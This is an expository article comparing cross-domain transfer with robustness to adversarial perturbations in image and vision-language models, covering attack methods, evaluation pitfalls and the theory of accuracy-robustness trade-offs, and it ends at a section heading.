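# Transfer across tasks and domains versus robustness to small input perturbations

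## What transfer and robustness each measure

In machine learning, transfer is good performance on tasks or data other than those a model was trained on, with or without further training. Robustness to small perturbations means that the model still gives the right answer after a slight change to its input that doesn't change what the right answer is. Papers use "robust" for both properties, which causes confusion because a model can transfer well and still have almost no robustness to small perturbations.

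CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, transfers well to new datasets but is not robust to small perturbations. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, tested one version of it on 16 image-classification datasets, covering subjects from pets and aircraft to textures and satellite photographs. Without further training for these datasets, CLIP averaged 65.60% accuracy. They then used an attack algorithm that could change each colour value in an image by at most 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice. Average accuracy fell to 0.35%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it fell from 87.55% to 0.11%. Random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so the attack pushes the model towards wrong answers rather than just hiding information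 from it.

*FPT-Noise* (2025) reports that undefended CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.12% to 0.74% even when an attack may move each value by only a single level. Other image-text models are also vulnerable. When Cui and colleagues attacked photographs from the Flickr30k collection, the share for which SigLIP ranked a correct caption first fell from 88.30% to 1.00%. For CoCa, a larger model, it fell from 89.10% to 6.90%.

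The first reports of such failures date from 2013. Battista Biggio and colleagues computed changes that made classifiers misread handwritten digits and classify malicious PDF files as harmless. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too faint to see could make image networks misclassify photographs, and called the altered inputs adversarial examples.

A surface perturbation is a small change to an input, such as a typo or faint noise, that leaves the input's meaning and correct answer the same. An adversarial perturbation is a surface perturbation that someone found by searching for changes that make the model fail.

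### Ways to do well on unfamiliar tasks

Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks at once. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the common design, in which a shared backbone network turns the input into features and a separate decoder for each task turns those features into an answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of the task losses, $\sum_c \lambda_c L_c$, where $L_c$ is the loss on task $c$ and $\lambda_c$ its weight. According to *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), sharing parameters means a model needs less computation to run and often generalises better. But multi-task learning is a training method, and using it does not establish transfer, which is an outcome. For example, training a network on eleven tasks does not show how well it would do on a twelfth.

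Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new data, usually for a narrower purpose. This can make the model less capable outside that purpose. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* that changing CLIP's weights degrades its generalisation even when the new training images are clean.

In zero-shot use, a model performs a task without any training examples of it. CLIP was pretrained on more than 400 million image-text pairs from the web to give an image and its own caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog". CLIP encodes the photograph and each sentence as vectors, then picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the photograph. The user can list any classes, so the same model can be applied to 16 datasets in a row.

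A domain is a source of data with its own statistics, such as photographs, sketches or medical images. Domain generalisation is the study of models that must work in a domain absent from their training. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes the usual set-up, in which a model trains on N source domains and has no access to samples from the target domain. The target loss cannot be computed during training, so most methods minimise the average loss on the sources in the hope that it approximates the target loss.

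### An average and a maximum

Suppose a model with parameters $\theta$ receives an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and let the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ be a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Success across $K$ domains, with data distributions $D_1, \dots, D_K$, corresponds to a low value of

$$R_{\text{domains}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right].$$

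Robustness corresponds to a low value of a different quantity, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make as measured by a stated norm. Both formulas take an average over examples, written $\mathbb{E}$. $R_{\text{domains}}$ uses each input unchanged, while $R_{\text{adv}}$ first replaces each input with the worst version the attacker could choose within the budget.

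A model's average accuracy over perturbations can be far higher than its worst-case accuracy. If one in a million of the allowed perturbed versions of each test image fools a model, its accuracy is 99.9999% on random versions but 0% when the tester can find the bad ones. Testing on more domains does not expose the problem, because each new domain adds more unmodified images. One explanation for why the bad versions exist is that models rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, 2022) proposes an intermediate target, robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them, which the model in this example would meet.

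The phrase "worst case" can also apply to domain generalisation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts that researchers first posed that problem in terms of the average over domains and later in terms of the worst domain. Using the worst domain guards against a model that handles photographs well but sketches badly. However, the loss within the worst domain, here sketches, is still an average over unmodified images.

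Definitions of adversarial robustness also differ in whether the adversary picks one perturbation for all inputs or a new one for each. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write adversarial robustness as $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} \mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y)$, with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, this formula picks a single $\delta$ for all inputs, which is a universal perturbation, a fixed change that makes a model fail on most inputs. The standard definition lets the adversary choose a new $\delta$ for each input, so it is at least as hard to satisfy. Mao and colleagues instead measure the largest change in loss within the perturbation budget. A model that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust by this measure, so results should be reported with ordinary accuracy.

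Experiments mostly report accuracies rather than losses. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy after a stated attack has replaced each input with the worst version it could find within the budget. Researchers can also average robust accuracy over many domains, and the 0.35% for CLIP is such an average.

### Budgets and norms

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number. For an image, the perturbation is a list of changes to colour values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in the list. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, as in straight-line distance.

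A perturbation budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated, because the norm determines which changes the budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which software usually rescales from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. Changing every value by 2 levels on the original scale gives a perturbation with L-infinity norm 2/255, about 0.008, and L2 norm $\sqrt{3072} \times 2/255$, about 0.43. Changing a single value by 100 levels gives a perturbation whose L-infinity and L2 norms are both about 0.39. An L-infinity budget of 2/255 therefore allows only the first change, and an L2 budget of 0.4 allows only the second.

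Neither norm matches what people see as similar. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that two images close in such a norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart in it, because a slight rotation changes almost every pixel value and hardly changes how the picture looks. Text has no natural counterpart to either norm, so researchers count edited characters or words instead.

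### A ladder of tests

Tests of how a model copes with changed inputs differ mainly in who or what chooses the change. They form a rough ladder:

1. Natural distribution shift. The test data are unmodified but come from a new place, camera or style.
2. Random perturbation. Someone adds noise, blur or typos without looking at how the model responds.
3. The worst of several variants. The model sees a handful of versions of each input and has to get all of them right.
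4. An optimised attack. An algorithm uses the model's own responses or gradients to find a version that fails.

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Cui and colleagues measured CLIP's accuracy at 66.26% on ImageNet-R, which holds paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects in the photograph dataset ImageNet. That was higher than its 61.89% on ImageNet itself, but under adversarial attack its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 0.45%. Accuracy under natural shift also depends heavily on a model's ordinary accuracy, so benchmark studies often report effective robustness, which is how far accuracy under shift exceeds what ordinary accuracy would predict.

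The standard benchmark for random perturbations of images is ImageNet-C, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five levels of severity, some of them heavy. A companion set, ImageNet-P, covers fainter changes and counts how often the prediction flips as, for example, an image shifts sideways one pixel at a time. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, error on clean ImageNet images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but the additional error caused by corruptions did not shrink. Robustness to random noise is also weak evidence of robustness to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

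Engstrom and colleagues demonstrated the ladder most clearly, because they held the set of allowed changes fixed and varied only how they chose among them. They could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height. These changes are larger than noise of 2 levels, but the image still shows the same object. The grid search in the last row tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image.

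| How the change was chosen | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, 20% of images were classified correctly under each of ten random changes. If every image had the same independent 61% chance of being classified correctly under each change, the figure would be below 1%. Some images are therefore robust to most changes while others are misclassified under almost any, and the average over random changes doesn't show which are which.

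Current language models show a milder drop on the third rung. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions in families of four. Each family had one question and three close variants, with names swapped, clauses reordered or the layout of a picture altered. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Not all of that drop is sensitivity to wording, since about half of the shortfall across the 18 models came from questions that a model answered correctly on some tries and wrongly on others. The variants may also change the correct answer, so they are not strictly surface perturbations. Some failures do depend on the version, though. In one family about spatial reasoning,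 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused little trouble.

Worst-case robustness implies average-case robustness only within the same set of allowed changes. A model's average error over a set of rotations can't exceed its error on the worst ones, but the model may still fail under a different kind of change. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks that had gone through adversarial training, which uses inputs perturbed to raise the model's loss, in this case within an L-infinity budget. Against the grid of rotations and shifts, such a network scored 6.02% on CIFAR-10, hardly better than the ordinary network. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network.

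### How attacks search

Trying every perturbation is feasible for rotations, which have three adjustable numbers, but not for an image with thousands of colour values. Attacks on pixels therefore usually follow the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each value. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so these attacks are called "white-box". A "black-box" attack uses only the model's outputs.

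The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes one step. It moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It usually starts from a random point in the permitted region, and whenever a step leaves the region, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar heights, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack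 would do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

PGD still requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) removed that choice in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs Auto-PGD with two different loss functions, then FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, and finally Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction exceeded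 10%.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many of those inflated figures come from gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative, even though harmful perturbations still exist.

Croce and Hein give an example that needs no deliberate defence at all. A classifier produces a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows is

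$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When the model is nearly certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is tiny and the computer's limited precision rounds the result to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes the model this certain without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a published CIFAR-10 model and found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack stalled. After they divided the scores by a constant, the same attack succeeded far more often, even though the classifier's decisions were the same. Auto-PGD's second loss function addresses the problem by using a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

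Gradients can also mislead when they don't vanish. In the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, a 200-step gradient attack left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 62.69% accuracy, while ten random guesses lowered it to 20.13%. The gradient attack had got stuck at poor local maxima, so relying on it alone would have made the network look fairly robust.

A serious evaluation therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose a defence rounds the pixel values before they reach the classifier. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and standard PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing gradients, put it back when checking the result, and often break the defence. No fixed suite of attacks can cover every such trick, and Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as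 a minimal test for new defences rather than a final one.

A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. CLIP's 0.35% is reliable even though the attack used only two of AutoAttack's four components, at 20 steps each, because every failure is an actual image that the model got wrong. A high figure from the same attack would be much less reliable.

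## Theory: why success on many domains does not bound the worst case

A constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, is stable but useless, so stability under perturbation doesn't imply transfer. The converse fails too, and a simple identity shows where. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, which is 100% minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

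$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is 100% minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier classifies correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary.

A test on a new domain measures the natural error there but not the boundary error. In the tests of CLIP on 16 datasets, the natural error was 34.40% and the robust error was 99.65%, so the boundary error was 65.25%. Nearly every image that CLIP classified correctly could be misclassified after a perturbation within the allowed budget.

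In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every interval correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a natural and a robust error of 50%. Adding more intervals, or testing on any selection of them, would leave the first classifier's natural error at zero.

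### A fragile classifier with 99.87% accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a less contrived example. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

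When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more informative. Averaging keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average matches the label with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

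Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most 0.06. Shifting every weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of the average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The shift is only 6% of each weak feature's standard deviation, but it is six times the standard deviation of the average. If each weak feature instead moves by 0.06 in a random direction, the changes nearly cancel and accuracy stays at 99.86%.

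An attacker with a budget below 1 cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$. So a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attacker.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have the best of both. If clean accuracy is at least $1 - \delta$, robust accuracy against an attacker with $\epsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

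which is $19\delta$ here. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The attack makes the weak features of a $+1$ example look exactly like those of an ordinary $-1$ example. A classifier that still predicts $+1$ must rely on the strong feature over the weak ones, so it will also misclassify unattacked $-1$ examples whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so every 19 points of robust accuracy lowers clean accuracy by at least one point.

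More data can't remove this limit, because even the classifier with the lowest possible natural error, which combines both kinds of feature, falls from 99.95% accuracy to below 1% under the attack. But the training objective does matter. For linear classifiers and slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$), Tsipras and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss makes both accuracies equal to $p$.

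### Adding domains to the example

Tsipras and colleagues considered only one data distribution. The extension below is an illustration that goes beyond their paper.

Suppose a developer trains on three domains of equal size. The weak features behave identically in all of them, but the strong feature is right 95% of the time in domain A, 50% in domain B and 5% in domain C. The background of a photograph might behave like the strong feature, helping to identify an animal in one collection and misleading in another. Across the three domains, the strong feature is right half the time, so it provides no information about the label. The best classifier for the combined data ignores it and averages the weak features.

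| Classifier | A | B | C | Average | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Average of weak features | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Broad training now favours the fragile features, and the resulting classifier will transfer to any further domain that leaves them intact. Selecting models by their accuracy on the worst domain instead of their average accuracy favours the same features. The theorem also applies to the combined data with $p = 0.5$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 1% robust accuracy, down from at most 19%.

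Training against the attacker in domain A alone instead produces the classifier that relies on the strong feature, and that classifier scores 5% in domain C. Moayeri and colleagues later studied cases like this, where adversarial training makes a model worse under natural shift.

Extra domains would help if they varied the weak features themselves. Suppose we replace B and C with a domain D, where the strong feature is still right 95% of the time but each weak feature has mean $-0.03y$. Across A and D together, the weak features do not help predict the label, so the best classifier uses the strong feature and scores 95% with or without an attack. D helps because its weak features look just like those of A after the attack. However, clean accuracy in A falls by nearly five points.

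A milder change isn't enough to make the classifier robust. Suppose the second domain's weak features are pure noise with mean zero. The best classifier for the two domains still relies on the average of the weak features whenever that average is far from zero, and the attacker can push it there. Robust accuracy over both domains is then about 14%.

There is no particular reason to expect ordinary new domains, such as sketches or photographs from another camera, to reverse thousands of faint patterns at once, but a developer can build domains that do. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim et al., 2023) treated each type of attack as a training domain and applied a domain generalisation method that encourages similar performance on all of them. Accuracy against ensembles of attacks rose from 3.4% for the best existing method to 25.9% on MNIST, and from 16.9% to 23.5%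 on CIFAR-10, but the models still failed on roughly three quarters of the inputs.

Methods that target natural shift offer no such protection. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, Zou and Liu (2023) found that existing methods of this kind are vulnerable to adversarial attack. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) compared data modification methods and found that more data improved accuracy outside the training domain, while filtering the training data hurt adversarial robustness on every benchmark.

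Many of these methods look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. *On the Connection Between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Xin et al., 2023) uses perturbations from adversarial training to remove features that vary between domains, and this improved generalisation. In the example with domains A, B and C, the strong feature is the one that varies, so removing it would leave only the fragile ones.

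### Non-robust features in photographs

The example would matter little if real images had no counterpart to the weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for one. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho,$$

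and $\gamma$-robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker perturbs the input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive, and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In the worked example, the attack reduces the usefulness of each weak feature from 0.03 to $-0.03$ and that of the strong feature from 0.90 to 0.84.

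To find out whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and computed a small perturbation that made the network assign the image to it.
3. They relabelled the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat".
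4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set, with unmodified photographs and correct labels.

One version used randomly chosen target classes, so what a person sees in an image was almost unrelated to its new label. The other used a fixed target for each class, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
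|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed-target result is more convincing because a small amount of information about the visible content can leak into the random-target labels. With fixed targets, a network that learned from visible shapes would label dogs as cats and do worse than chance on real photographs. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

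In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build images that contained mainly the features it relied on, then trained a new network on those images with standard training. The new network had good accuracy on unperturbed images and some robustness to attacks, although its training included no adversarial examples.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes how general these features are. The researchers trained networks on the two kinds of constructed dataset with methods that use no labels, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to represent two altered copies of the same image similarly. They then compared the accuracy with what the same method achieved on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, non-robust features retained 64.5% of the accuracy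 under supervised learning but only 7.4% under contrastive learning. Robust features retained 88.0% and 77.5%. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

This weakens the analogy with the worked example, where the weak features help every learner equally, but it doesn't suggest that a broader training method brings robustness. In the same experiments, label-free networks trained on the supposedly robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack, and even the supervised network's robustness was limited. CLIP, which learns contrastively from images and captions, also fails under attack. Networks trained in different ways may rely on different fragile patterns, which would fit the group's other finding that adversarial examples made for one way of training seldom fool networks trained in another.

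Non-robust features may not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit these features. Their own experiment shows that a network can classify ordinary photographs accurately using non-robust features, so you can't tell from a high score which kind of feature a network uses.

### Robust learning can need more data

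Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take more data than learning an accurate one. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, $+\theta$ and $-\theta$, in $d$ dimensions. The length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough, with high probability, to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

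Robustness within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ needs a number of examples $n$ that satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d} \le \frac{n}{\epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \le c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. For a fixed budget, the requirement grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, so four times as many dimensions call for about twice as many examples. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm of any kind does noticeably better under attack than the constant classifier.

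In the proof, the learner sees only a few noisy examples, so its best estimate of $\theta$ has only small entries. An attacker can then subtract the whole estimate without exceeding the budget, which leaves the learner unable to tell the two classes apart. The attack needs only one fixed perturbation per class, so the bound also covers a shift in the data that doesn't depend on the classifier.

The size of the penalty depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding-like layer sharply reduced the number of examples needed for robust training. On CIFAR-10, whose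 images are in colour, it made no significant difference.

The experiments matched the theory. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack.

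The theorem counts only examples from the same distribution, so examples from other domains do not count toward the number required. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, enough data will produce a classifier that is both accurate and robust, as long as the perturbation budget is small, but the conflict between accuracy and robustness that Tsipras and colleagues describe persists even with infinite data.

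### Are accuracy and robustness in conflict?

The worked example is enough to show that success on clean data doesn't guarantee robustness, since one counterexample suffices. The claim that the two conflict is much stronger, because it means that no classifier can have both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, restates the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a claim that distributions with such a trade-off exist. That leaves open whether photographs follow such a distribution.

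Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They measured how far each test image was from the closest training image of a different class, using the L-infinity norm on colour values between 0 and 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class |
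|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker can't turn an image of one class into any image of another class in the dataset. The training images are similarly far apart, except for a few duplicates and very noisy examples.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation makes a perfect classifier possible. If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. After a perturbation of size $r$, an input is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other class, so the answer stays correct, apart from ties at exactly $r$. This classifier's scores change slowly around the data, a property called local Lipschitzness. Clean accuracy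 implies robustness when a classifier has this property and a large enough margin between its scores, but testing on more domains doesn't measure either.

They reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the two classes in the worked example aren't separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features can take any value. The theorem also requires a perturbation budget of at least $2\eta$, the full distance between the class means in each weak feature, whereas the usual budgets are small compared with the distances between real images.

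However, the measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because the worked example would pass the same test. If we draw 50,000 examples from it, then with near certainty every pair with different labels differs by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the attack budget of 0.06. This is because points in 10,000 dimensions are almost always far apart, whatever their labels. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this distribution can exceed 19% robust accuracy. Large distances between differently labeled examples in a finite dataset show that some classifier is accurate and robust on that dataset, but not that one exists for new images.

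Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution unless the recorded images represent it well. People easily recognise the perturbed photographs, which is a better reason to expect that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, a robust model might have to be a few points less accurate, but that is no reason to expect a collapse like CLIP's.

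A robust classifier can also exist but be too large to build. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network with roughly $Nd$ parameters can robustly classify $N$ separated training points in $d$ dimensions, but that low robust error on new points can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$. The exponential requirement holds even when a linear classifier separates the two classes. If the data lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, the requirement is exponential in $k$ instead. These bounds are for the hardest distributions of each kind, and photographs may be easier.

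In other theoretical work, clean accuracy and robustness conflict in some settings but not in others. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) computes the best attainable combinations of clean and adversarial error with unlimited data, for an attacker who may shift the whole data distribution by a limited distance. It finds trade-offs in regression and classification, but none for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes when perturbations are measured in the L2 norm. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, even with unlimited data, adversarial training either leaves clean accuracy unchanged or lowers it by a fixed amount, depending on the parameters of the setting. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial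 training* (2026) describes an earlier result that, as the allowed perturbation shrinks to zero, adversarial training selects the classifier with the shortest decision boundary from those with the lowest clean error.

In practice, robust models still lose some accuracy on clean inputs, but less than they used to. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 93.81% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a 10-step PGD attack. Adversarial training gave 83.51% and 43.51%. The most robust model reached 84.69% and 52.32%. It combined dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, with TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their identity and that penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was about 50 points higher on training images than on test images, so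 Yang and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to poor generalisation by current methods. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### No conflict and still no guarantee

Even if Yang and colleagues are right that photographs allow both accuracy and robustness, ordinary training may still pick a fragile classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that this happens in a setting where the two don't conflict. Their data form $k$ clusters whose centres are orthogonal vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$. Some clusters are labelled $+1$ and the others $-1$. A two-layer network that uses a separate neuron for each cluster can be almost perfectly accurate and withstand L2 perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

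Gradient descent, starting from small random weights, finds a different solution, in which each neuron learns the average of all the cluster centres on its side. Clean accuracy is still nearly perfect, but a perturbation of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ reduces robust accuracy to close to zero. With 100 clusters, that is about a tenth of what the better network withstands, up to constants. Much as in the worked example, the attack moves the input slightly against every cluster centre on the correct side and towards every centre on the other, and the averaging neurons add up these small movements.

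More detailed labels solve the problem in this setting. When the network has to predict which cluster an input came from, gradient descent learns each centre separately, and the resulting two-way classifier is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. The same pattern appeared in real images. One network was trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes and another on two groups made by merging them. When both had to predict the group, the network trained on ten classes was more robust as the attack budget grew.

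Extra supervision can therefore make a network robust without training it on attacks, but more labels don't guarantee this. Li, Pan and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts every cluster correctly and is still as fragile as the averaging one. The benefit depended on which accurate solution gradient descent found, and on labels that separated the features the network would otherwise have averaged. An extra task with a different kind of label may not separate those features, though it might help in other ways, for example if different tasks' gradients partly cancel in a shared network.

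## Controlled experiments that add training tasks to one network

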